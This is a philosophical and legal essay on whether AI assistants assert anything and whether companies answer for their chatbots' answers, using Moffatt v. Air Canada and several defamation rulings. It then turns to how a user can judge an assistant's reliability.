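Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer asserts nothing, but they attribute this to its inability to defend a reading, tell a story or understand what "20 degrees" means. They think that if it gained these abilities one by one, it would become less obvious that it couldn't assert anything. This weakens the example, because the thermometer lacks so much besides interests. But a thermometer that could argue for its readings would still lose nothing when people stopped believing it, so Butlin and Viebahn could still deny that anyone can sanction it.

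### Asserting to some degree

Williams and Bayne's own proposal is that AI assistants, like toddlers, make proto-assertions. A toddler who is asked about her day and answers "Zoo!" seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but she may only half understand the word and have little idea what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne compare proto-assertion to a child's first steps, which are not quite walking. Assistants have a different mixture of abilities from toddlers. They probably grasp many concepts and the norms of assertion better, though Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

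Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. They find it unclear what it would mean to perform part of a promise, a bet or an assertion. Williams and Bayne can reply that people acquire the necessary abilities gradually, even if a mature speaker either asserts something or doesn't.

This reply is convincing about abilities, but calling an assistant a proto-asserter doesn't tell the traveller whether it owes her anything. When a toddler gets something wrong, adults correct her, and ask somebody else if the matter is important. They don't hold her to a weaker version of a clerk's commitment. Responsibility can be partial, as when a tired clerk is less to blame than a careless one, but somebody still has to bear it.

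### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) notes that most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, since no one intended it and the program isn't following linguistic conventions. But someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the reply "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks, so its words have meaning within the game even though they are literally meaningless.

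This kind of make-believe serves a practical purpose rather than being enjoyed for its own sake. If someone explains that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot to find a real town. This works whether or not anyone intended Italy to look like a boot. Likewise, an actor can use a banana as the knife that stabs Caesar, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended.

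Mallory uses the idea to reinterpret a famous story about ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who watched him work on the program for months. When she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks it more plausible that she was imagining a conversation, because otherwise she would have had to believe that a program she had seen him write was an intelligent being. On this account, users can converse with a chatbot without being deluded about it, though some are.

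Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats an assistant as merely a better prop than a calculator, even though the two work differently inside. Make-believe is also limited because it explains how a user understands an answer but gives her no reason to believe it. The boot helps people find Crotone only because Italy really has that shape. Similarly, the traveller may interpret the "yes" by imagining a helpful clerk, but she learns the fare rule only if the assistant's answers follow the airline's actual rules.

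### Respect between speakers

Almotahari answers the question about the loudspeaker with an argument about how people pass on knowledge when conversation goes well:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer, which means giving the hearer's purpose in the conversation its proper weight and speaking accordingly.
2. Current language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
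4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, by giving their word.
5. That in turn requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So current models can't assert anything.

Almotahari supports the second step with an unusual argument about respect. People who work together owe each other the respect they receive, because taking it without returning it is freeloading. The traveller would owe the clerk an apology or an explanation if she walked off while he was mid-sentence, but she owes an assistant nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the assistant never respected her.

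Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them with players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game, even though they know it isn't real. People can owe discursive respect only to something that disrespect can harm, perhaps by making it feel small, and Almotahari thinks current models can't suffer in this way.

The example of the tab is more persuasive about what users owe than about what assistants can do. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to take someone's purpose into account and act on it, and it isn't obvious why only a vulnerable being could have one. Almotahari replies that people apply psychological words too loosely, as when they say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and that a state should be judged by whether it plays the same part as respect does between people, which includes creating an obligation to return it. A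 critic can accept that test and still say that a system without vulnerability might do everything else that respect does, including getting the fare rule right for this traveller.

Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense. A small child who can't yet cooperate in conversation may assert things in the everyday sense, but passes on knowledge in a different way. The same could be true of models, which Almotahari compares to reliable clocks and animals that signal to each other. So, on this argument, the traveller can learn the rule from an assistant if she has independent evidence that it is reliable.

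### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that it is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat her sentence is about, even when her listeners naturally interpret it otherwise.

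They extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and it could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear when said in Toronto but may be about a car when said in London. Something has to connect the speaker with one set of conventions. It is enough that Sita's concept of the flying mammal leads her to use the word, even without a conscious intention.

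Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this. The software divides text into pieces that often don't match meaningful units, and gives each piece the same number whatever the word means in context. Training then teaches the model which pieces tend to follow which. Readers who find the output meaningful are pretending that a competent speaker produced it and supplying what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning".

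The technical part of the argument is its weak point. A model starts from the same list of numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but each layer of the network then adjusts those numbers to fit the surrounding words. "Bat" in a passage about caves therefore gets a different internal representation from "bat" in a cricket report, and the difference affects the text that follows. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't fairly say that nothing in the model distinguishes the two senses, though they can still insist that such representations are open to many interpretations.

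Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a model's words could inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. In a version of their example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that she must at least intend to use the name as her source did. Someone who reads about Napoleon and then names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't talking about the emperor when they use the name for their pet.

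In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton denies that every meaningful text needs an intention behind it. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passer-by can read the note and take an umbrella. Maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people use them, correct them and draw conclusions from them, and Leighton thinks this is enough to give them content. This account seems to fit an assistant's answer better, since the traveller can check its wording against the fare rules and find it wrong. But a map isn't committed to anything, so showing that an answer has meaning doesn't show that the assistant has asserted it.

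### Choosing the sense of assertion that matters

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, a talk for the NOVA Institute of Philosophy, Marsili suggests that the dispute has lasted because philosophers have several conceptions of assertion, which machine utterances satisfy to different degrees. If asserting is presenting something as true, the assistant's "yes" qualifies fairly easily. If asserting is expressing a belief, much depends on whether the states that Marks and Tegmark found count as beliefs. If asserting requires commitment, the answer depends on whether anyone can hold an assistant to what it says.

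This explains the conflicting intuitions well, but it isn't enough for a person who needs to decide something. The traveller wants to know whether the assistant is answerable for its "yes", so she needs the conception that involves commitment. Under Marsili's definition, she has to ask about accountability and discursive responsibility separately.

A 2025 forum essay by TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, denies that models have either. The essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as their own. When people assert something in public, they stake some of their reputation on it. Others remember who has been right about what, ask follow-up questions and trace claims back to whoever first made them. TsviBT thinks text from a model frustrates all this because there is no thinker behind it whose views could develop under questioning.

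Commenters objected that models do investigate, since they look things up, run code and correct themselves. TsviBT answered that this kind of investigation doesn't produce interesting new concepts. The commenters have the stronger argument in the traveller's case, because she only needs someone to look up a rule.

Another commenter compared two posts. One gives an easily checked 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture. The other collects veterans' accounts of abuses in the Vietnam War. If a model had generated both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. A fare rule is more like the number, because the traveller can look for it on the airline's website. If she asked what other bereaved passengers had gone through at the refund desk, invented answers would be no use to her.

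### Scoring a current assistant

Current assistants are fairly good at the behaviour that goes with discursive responsibility. When a user asks "Is that true?", an assistant will offer reasons, search for a source or withdraw the claim. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms in this way from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. Leighton thinks models respond to the norms but don't own them. On this view, the traveller can expect an answer to her challenge much as she can expect a lift to come when she presses the button. A useless reply gives her reason to think the product is poor, but the assistant hasn't broken an obligation to her.

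An assistant's retractions help a user judge its answers only if it retracts wrong answers more readily than right ones. If it retracts both equally readily whenever a user objects, a retraction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the original answer was wrong.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a way for people to challenge an answer without relying on the assistant to defend it. In its example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary has been seriously corrupt. Jülich argues that a flat yes or no in such high-stakes matters requires a certificate showing what entitles the machine to give it, which auditors can check and the public can contest. A dated link to the airline's current rules would help the traveller in a similar way on a small scale, because she could examine the grounds herself, whether or not the assistant had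 any duty to supply them.

The case that assistants are accountable is much weaker. The traveller can give the answer a bad rating, warn her friends or switch to a competitor. These resemble the sanctions people use on one another, and they may hurt the provider. But in Marsili's sense, speakers are accountable only if it is fair to criticise them. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that an assistant has no interests, it is no more a fair target of criticism than a thermometer is. On current evidence, assistants show much of the behaviour of discursive responsibility, but it isn't clear that they have the obligation, and there is no good reason to think they are accountable.

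Memory would improve the first score. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) examines chatbots' apologies for mistakes. But an assistant with no record of earlier chats can only take the user's word for what it said in them, so apologising for an old answer doesn't retract any particular claim. If it keeps a record, the traveller can return after her flight, point to the "yes" and ask for the grounds. But memory alone doesn't give an assistant anything to lose by being wrong.

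It is also unclear whether the commitment would belong to the conversation, the model or the product. The same model may be answering thousands of people at once, and the provider may replace it next month while keeping the product's name. If the speaker is the conversation, it may be over before the airline refuses her claim. If it is the model, she may find a different one when she complains. The product lasts longer, but when its model changes it resembles an airline's information desk, where a new clerk can correct a former colleague's mistake without being to blame for it. A more persistent identity would at least let users question and criticise the same thing over time.

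Later training raises a related problem. If the provider uses the traveller's bad rating, the next version may answer fare questions more carefully. This would partly meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition that the speaker be sensitive to its credibility. But the correction would change a later version, possibly one she never used. It would benefit future customers, as recalibrating a thermometer benefits whoever reads it next.

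### Consequences for the two routes to belief

The positions in this debate differ mainly over whether an assistant can give the traveller its assurance, as a clerk can. Its answer can count as evidence under any of them.

| If this is right | Assurance from the assistant | The answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sanction the assistant | None, because it has no accountability to offer | Possible if training has made wrong answers rarer |
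| It makes proto-assertions | Weak at best, with no clear account of what it owes the user | Possible, and its belief-like states may help to explain why it is right |
| Talking to it is make-believe | Only within the game | Possible, much as with a reading from an instrument |
| It can't respect its hearers | None, because it can't give its word | Possible with independent evidence of reliability |
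| Its outputs are meaningless | None, because it has made no claim to vouch for | Possible once the reader has supplied a meaning |
| It asserts in some senses only | Only if it meets the conception that involves commitment | Possible in every sense |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people gain knowledge from AI outputs. But they add that if the outputs are meaningless, they aren't testimony, which leaves open how people gain that knowledge.

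The condition that Butlin and Viebahn think assistants fail matters much less on the evidential view. If training that penalises errors leads a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, the answers it does give are better evidence, whether or not the model minds the penalty as a clerk would.

If assistants turned out to have interests and to be fully accountable, a defender of the assurance view could say that the assistant had given her its word. She would still need to know whether it was any better informed than an honest clerk who had never read the rules. And if it was wrong, it could apologise but would have no money of its own to refund her with.

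She might look to a company instead, on the theory that the assistant speaks as its proxy. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that commitments in speech always attach to the particular speaker, so a company can't fill the gap merely by owning the machine.

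## Finding out whether a company answers for what its assistant says

When a spokesperson announces that an airline has dropped a route, the airline has asserted it, and reporters who find out that it is false will blame the airline. This is a proxy assertion, in which a principal (the airline) asserts something through a proxy (the spokesperson). *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) extended the idea to machines.

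### Nickel's proposal

Nickel was writing about simpler systems, such as programs that turn map data into driving directions. Even their output can be new. Google's directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may be a message that no human being has ever considered, so their content doesn't come from an engineer. But Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, so he divided the speaker's role. The machine supplies the words and their content, and the person or company ultimately responsible, if there is one, gives them the force of an assertion.

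In Nickel's example, Bart gives his eight-year-old daughter Lisa some money and sends her to buy whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy flour, but she doesn't need to be able to do business in general. If she does the job adequately and someone asks why she bought whole wheat, Bart is the one who should answer.

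The airline's chatbot fits this pattern. Nobody at the airline chose the word "yes", just as Bart didn't choose a brand, but the airline gave the chatbot the job of answering customers' questions about fares. The job also limits what the airline answers for. Similarly, if Lisa promised the shopkeeper that her father would repaint the shop, Bart could fairly reply that he had only sent her for flour.

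Nickel foresaw that companies would stretch this excuse. If a company's ticket-selling system missed a recent price rise, the company might say that the resulting agreements didn't reflect its intentions and so didn't bind it. It would in effect be claiming that nobody was responsible for what the system said. Nickel concluded that legal and institutional rules would partly determine whom a computer speaks for.

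### Chats without a clear principal

Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chat with a general-purpose assistant has no obvious counterpart to Bart. The software composes each answer without direct human involvement, unlike a recorded station announcement or a phone reading out a text message from your brother. Green and Michel describe a case with a clearer principal, a police department that implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues. But Williams and Bayne point out that the example covers only systems that an organisation uses to produce text on its own behalf and whose output it endorses wholesale.

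That restriction is useful for the traveller. The airline put a chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares. The provider of the other assistant offers her help with almost any question, and probably nobody there has a view about this airline's bereavement policy. The provider may still be at fault for selling a poor product, but that is different from telling her that she can claim after the flight.

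Williams and Bayne also discuss a dilemma for the proxy view, from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit for that person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom also makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks, and others can sanction them for getting it wrong. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy view leaves out how much they contribute. If they are more like free spokespersons, they need the mental abilities and exposure to sanctions that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

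This is a serious problem for a theory of what chatbots do, but less so for the traveller, who only needs to know whether the airline is committed to the answer. An airline can authorise answers in advance without choosing them, as it does whenever it puts a new clerk behind a desk.

### Whether the chatbot itself must be responsible

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that even a willing company can't take over everything a chatbot seems to owe its user. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody is an appropriate target. In a standard example, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

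The argument about chatbots has five steps:

1. People have no way to describe what a sophisticated chatbot does except in words such as "said", "promised" and "apologised".
2. These words normally imply obligations to a particular hearer. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you that this is true.
3. The company neither controlled nor foresaw the particular statement, so it doesn't have that obligation.
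4. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of having it either.
5. So people must either broaden their concept of responsibility to include chatbots, or accept that chatbots don't really speak.

The paper recommends broadening the concept. Its examples make the third step plausible. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology, because it sold you the chocolate. If Alexa wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, blaming Amazon seems misplaced, unless the errors persist so long that the product counts as defective.

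The first step is weaker than it looks. People also say that a clock tells the time, and they can't help shouting at vending machines, which doesn't show that the machines owe them anything. The third step depends heavily on the product in the paper's main example, an imaginary future Alexa that keeps learning in the buyer's home. Its manual includes a warning not to expect it to get everything right at first. The traveller hasn't bought the airline's chatbot or agreed to be patient with it. Lack of control also excuses less than the argument requires, since an airline can't predict everything a new clerk will say, and customers still expect it to stand by what clerks tell them.

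But the remark about the sun is a good comparison for the general-purpose assistant. If that assistant gets the fare wrong, perhaps nobody owed the traveller a correct answer to that particular question.

### What an accuracy warning takes back

Providers also warn users that an assistant's answers may be wrong. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects the notices that several providers displayed at the time. OpenAI's notice said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Google asked Gemini's users to double-check its responses, offered a button for doing so, and added that the button could make mistakes too. Microsoft told users of Copilot, then part of Bing, to check the facts before making decisions or acting on a response. Yet Microsoft also promised them "an actual answer"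 and compared the product to a research assistant. Google worded its warning differently when Gemini was called Bard, so the traveller should go by the notice on her screen.

A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't cancel a specific assertion. Authors often write in a preface that some errors must remain, and they still assert every sentence in the book. Likewise, a clerk may say "yes" while sitting under a sign that reads "Our staff sometimes make mistakes". The customer already knew that, so she can still ask whether the answer is true and complain if it isn't.

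On the assurance view, a speaker who asks you to check before acting withdraws at least part of the invitation to trust, so a traveller who buys a ticket on the strength of the answer alone has a weaker complaint. But the provider has also invited questions of this kind, and the answer itself is a flat "yes". It seems fair to give more weight to the words closest to the claim. "I couldn't confirm this airline's current rule", placed inside the answer, lowers the commitment much as a clerk's "I think so" does. A line that appears under every answer, right or wrong, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the traveller can't use it to work out which answers to doubt.

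### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made a similar argument about checking. Moffatt consulted its chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, and booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for the next day. Moffatt also phoned the airline and was told the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that anyone on the call mentioned claiming the reduced fare after travel.

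Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, within the 90 days the chatbot had stated, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page. The representative also said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada later said it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

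The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case on 14 February 2024 as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care,
- what it represented was untrue, inaccurate or misleading,
- it made the representation negligently,
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to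 make the chatbot accurate. It also hadn't explained why customers should trust its "Bereavement travel" page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02.

Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. This hardly affects the reasoning, since Rivers said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. A more important limit is that Rivers didn't have to decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but never produced them.

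PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

### Rulings on defamation

Most of the other prominent rulings concern defamation law, which protects the person a false statement is about. They help show whether judges treat an assistant's output as the company's own statement, but the traveller's complaint would be closer to Moffatt's.

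Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had used ChatGPT to summarise a complaint from an unrelated lawsuit. The summary included the false claim that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. A brief filed in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) records that in January 2024 the court refused to dismiss Walters's case. But on 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

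Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives two reasons: the warnings that ChatGPT sometimes generates inaccurate information, and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the output. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), from Mealey's, reports that Cason also held that Walters, as a public figure, couldn't prove actual malice, which in American law means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

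The ruling therefore doesn't show that a warning defeats every claim. Walters sued over something another person had read and not believed, whereas the traveller would be suing over a loss she suffered because she believed the answer. But if a provider escapes liability because no reasonable reader would take its assistant's output as fact, it can hardly also claim to have given users its word that the output is true.

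A German court, by contrast, held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. AI Overviews are the generated summaries that appear above Google's search results. Techdirt reported on 1 July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google in case 26 O 869/26. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, and it treated the overview as Google's own content. The ruling poses a problem for the idea that a general-purpose system has no principal. Presumably nobody at Google believed or endorsed those sentences, yet the court attributed them to Google, much as Nickel had expected legal rules to do.

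On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to continue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he alleges, among other things, that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault. Adams has not found Google liable, and Walters's suit was also allowed to continue before he lost.

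Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, Adams declined to rule out that the chatbot could review and understand its own programming, and the court may eventually have to decide whether to believe what it said about itself.

Less than two weeks before that ruling, Delaware officials announced a plan to give legal personhood to companies that run autonomously. If it becomes law, a chatbot could be acting for a company that no person runs. The traveller could sue that company, but she would want to know whether it had the money to pay her.

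### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want providers to have a responsibility that applies even when no one has been defamed. They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible and confident but contains inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. They worry mainly about the slow damage it does to science, education and shared knowledge. They searched European Union law for duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent they found was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

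Wachter and colleagues propose a duty to minimise careless speech for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on more varied and representative sources.

One objection is that somebody has to decide what the truth is. Wachter and colleagues criticise developers for reducing truth to agreement with training data, but accept that removing every falsehood before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge. Democratic processes and varied sources are a reasonable answer for disputed history, but they are less help with a fare rule, where the airline's current policy is right and a representative range of other sources may be wrong.

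The duty would also be hard to enforce, because the harms it targets are cumulative and, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, difficult to measure. Since it applies to the model's output as a whole, it might make assistants more reliable without making anyone responsible for a particular answer. A provider could halve its assistant's errors, comply fully, and still owe the traveller nothing for the one that misled her.

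### A certificate before a flat answer

Jülich's certificate requirement concerns the particular answer instead. Jülich argues that even a very reliable system hasn't shown what supports the claim it is making now. Under this requirement, a system with no certificate for a high-stakes claim should neither assert nor deny the claim, but reply "Undetermined".

Jülich's imaginary cabinet secretary is suspected of taking payments for oil leases. One part of the declared standard for serious corruption is that the benefit was worth at least $500,000. If auditors can verify that its value lies between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*, and the threshold is *t*, then the system may treat this part as

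- established if *l* ≥ *t*,
- refuted if *u* < *t*, and
- undetermined otherwise.

Partial records first put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, so they don't settle whether it exceeds $500,000. Later records narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, which shows that it does. The system must still certify the rest of the accusation, including that the payments were made in exchange for the leases, and it can do so only after a congressional committee reports. A citizen who accepts all of this can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold and why.

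A system can give a certified yes or no to every question within its scope only if it has a method for settling all of them. Where no such method exists, Jülich prefers to let the system answer "undetermined". Its designers could instead let it issue uncertified verdicts, treat a lack of proof as disproof, or exclude the hard questions.

Jülich's certificate has to show that the cited source supports the specific claim in the case at hand, so a link alone isn't enough. The reply from Air Canada's chatbot would have failed that test.

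Jülich discusses several difficulties. Certificates may be expensive, and a program can't easily pick out every claim in free-flowing text. A certificate may rest on a corrupt committee's findings. "Undetermined" can also do harm, for example if a benefits office has to decide a claim by a legal deadline. The rule covers only matters that affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests, and a $650 fare reduction probably isn't one of them.

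People might not read the certificates either. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Jülich treats this as a reason to require the system to have good grounds before it answers. The result also suggests that the proposal would depend mostly on auditors.

A certificate doesn't make anyone responsible, and Jülich says explicitly that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't give grounds for believing it. If the traveller had a dated copy of a rule that plainly covered her case, she wouldn't need a company to answer for the "yes".

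### Compensation and belief

Moffatt won the money 15 months after asking the chatbot, but the award didn't make the chatbot's answer true.

Liability does affect what the traveller can expect to get back. Suppose the reduction is worth $650 and the answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If it is wrong, she has an even chance of recovering the same amount from the company. Leaving aside her time and costs, her average return is

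650 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = $552.50

If she has nobody to claim from, it is 650 × 0.7, or $455. The difference of almost $100 might affect whether she buys the ticket, but in both cases she should be 70 per cent confident that the rule allows late claims.

She might care less about the rule than about whether she will be paid. The airline can honour a mistaken "yes", so its willingness to stand by its chatbot is a reason to believe that she will get the money, even if the published rule doesn't entitle her to it. The other provider could at most compensate her for not getting the reduction.

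Liability, like a penalty for clerks, makes answers more accurate only if the company corrects its assistant before customers rely on a wrong answer. Air Canada's representative mentioned updating the chatbot after Moffatt had sent the screenshot, when Moffatt had already relied on the chatbot's answer.

### Which of the two chatbots is backed

The traveller can ask four questions about each of them:

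1. Has a company put this chatbot here to answer its own customers on this subject?
2. Does that company decide the matter, or at least keep the official record of it?
3. Does a notice, or the answer itself, tell her not to rely on it for this purpose?
4. If the answer is wrong, can she prove what it said and take it to someone with the power to put things right?

For the airline's chatbot, the answer to the first two questions is yes. If the website tells customers to confirm fare rules with staff, the company's backing is weaker, though *Moffatt* doesn't settle how much weaker. She can make sure of the fourth by saving a dated screenshot that includes her question and the reply. Moffatt would have found it much harder to show what the chatbot had said without his screenshot.

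The general-purpose assistant fails the first two, and its provider probably asks her to check important answers. She should assume that nobody is backing its "yes", although it may still be the better informed of the two assistants. If she wants to rely on its answer, she can send it to the airline and ask for written confirmation.

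## Estimating how reliable the assistant is on the question asked

The traveller can still treat the general-purpose assistant's "yes" as evidence, even if no company vouches for it. A fuel gauge gives a driver good reason to think the tank is half full, although nobody vouches for each reading. But the gauge has to be reliable, and the driver needs some reason to think it is. Both conditions are harder to establish for an assistant's answer about fares than for a fuel gauge.

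### Instrument readings and testimony

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reviews several accounts of how people learn from instruments. Keith Lehrer thinks a user has to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and be able to answer objections to relying on it. On Ernest Sosa's account, her grounds for relying on it improve each time she sees it give a true output. Millar adds that the amount of fuel in a car causes the gauge's needle to stand where it does, and that the driver can recognise what the needle's position indicates. The traveller can't assume a similar connection between the airline's rule and the assistant's "yes", because the model may have based its answer on another airline's page.

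Freiman thinks these accounts don't suit assistants, because they deal with needles and lights and leave out the meaning of sentences. Accounts of testimony cover sentences, but they usually assume a speaker who intends to tell the hearer something, takes responsibility for its truth and can be trusted. Freiman also rejects the idea that an assistant passes on the testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, since those people never intended to tell its users anything.

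Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category. A person gains knowledge of a proposition by AI-testimony if

- the assistant's output states the proposition or lets her infer it,
- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved,
- receiving it feels to her much like receiving a person's testimony, and
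- the proposition is true.

None of these conditions concerns reliability. If the assistant had picked "yes" at random and the airline happened to pay after travel, the traveller would meet all four without knowing the rule. The category is more useful for describing where a belief came from. It excludes recorded messages, such as a defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach the pads, and would exclude an airline chatbot that only selects replies written by staff, even though those replies might well be more accurate than generated ones.

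Lackey, by contrast, does require reliability. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that she doesn't require the speaker to know that the testimony is true. So a clerk who doubts the fare manual but always reads it out correctly could give customers knowledge of the rules. Lackey doesn't extend this to machines, because she thinks only persons can testify, but Billy Wheeler extends it to some machines, provided they are reliable. The traveller can leave open whether the "yes" is testimony, since on either view she needs to know how often such answers are right.

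Marchal and colleagues likewise say that an AI system doesn't need to understand truth to produce justified outputs, as long as it tracks truth reliably. They also want its competence to be demonstrable. This matters here because an assistant could be highly competent at fare questions without the traveller having any evidence of it.

### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by how the user takes the assistant's output. A user who believes exactly what the assistant states treats it as a testifier, while one who works out something else from its answer treats it as an instrument. People can treat each other as instruments too. If a researcher knows that a man sees all colours reversed, she can learn that the sky is blue from his remark that it is yellow.

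Using a source as an instrument requires stability more than accuracy. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is never right, but its owner can still tell the time by subtracting ten minutes. She couldn't correct for a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese, using words for losing a fight or a lawsuit. A user who knows this can substitute the right word. The traveller could make a similar correction if she knew that the assistant always gave a particular competitor's rule, but she doesn't know of any such pattern.

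If she takes answers at face value, she may still be able to filter out some false ones. Iizuka lets *a* be the share of an assistant's answers that are true. The user's filtering ability, *b*, is the probability that she believes a true answer, and also the probability that she ignores a false one. An answer that she believes is then true with probability

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this is about 0.93, so a discerning user could learn a lot from a mediocre assistant. Her judgment has a likelihood ratio of b/(1 − b), which is 9 here. But if true and false fare rules look equally plausible to her, b is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The answers she believes are then right 60 per cent of the time, the same as the answers she ignores.

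### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such answers to both stages of training. For pre-training, they compare producing text with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from plausible errors, and prove that a model that would sort badly must also produce errors:

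rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two corrections

The corrections are small when the model is well calibrated and each question has far more wrong answers than right ones. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

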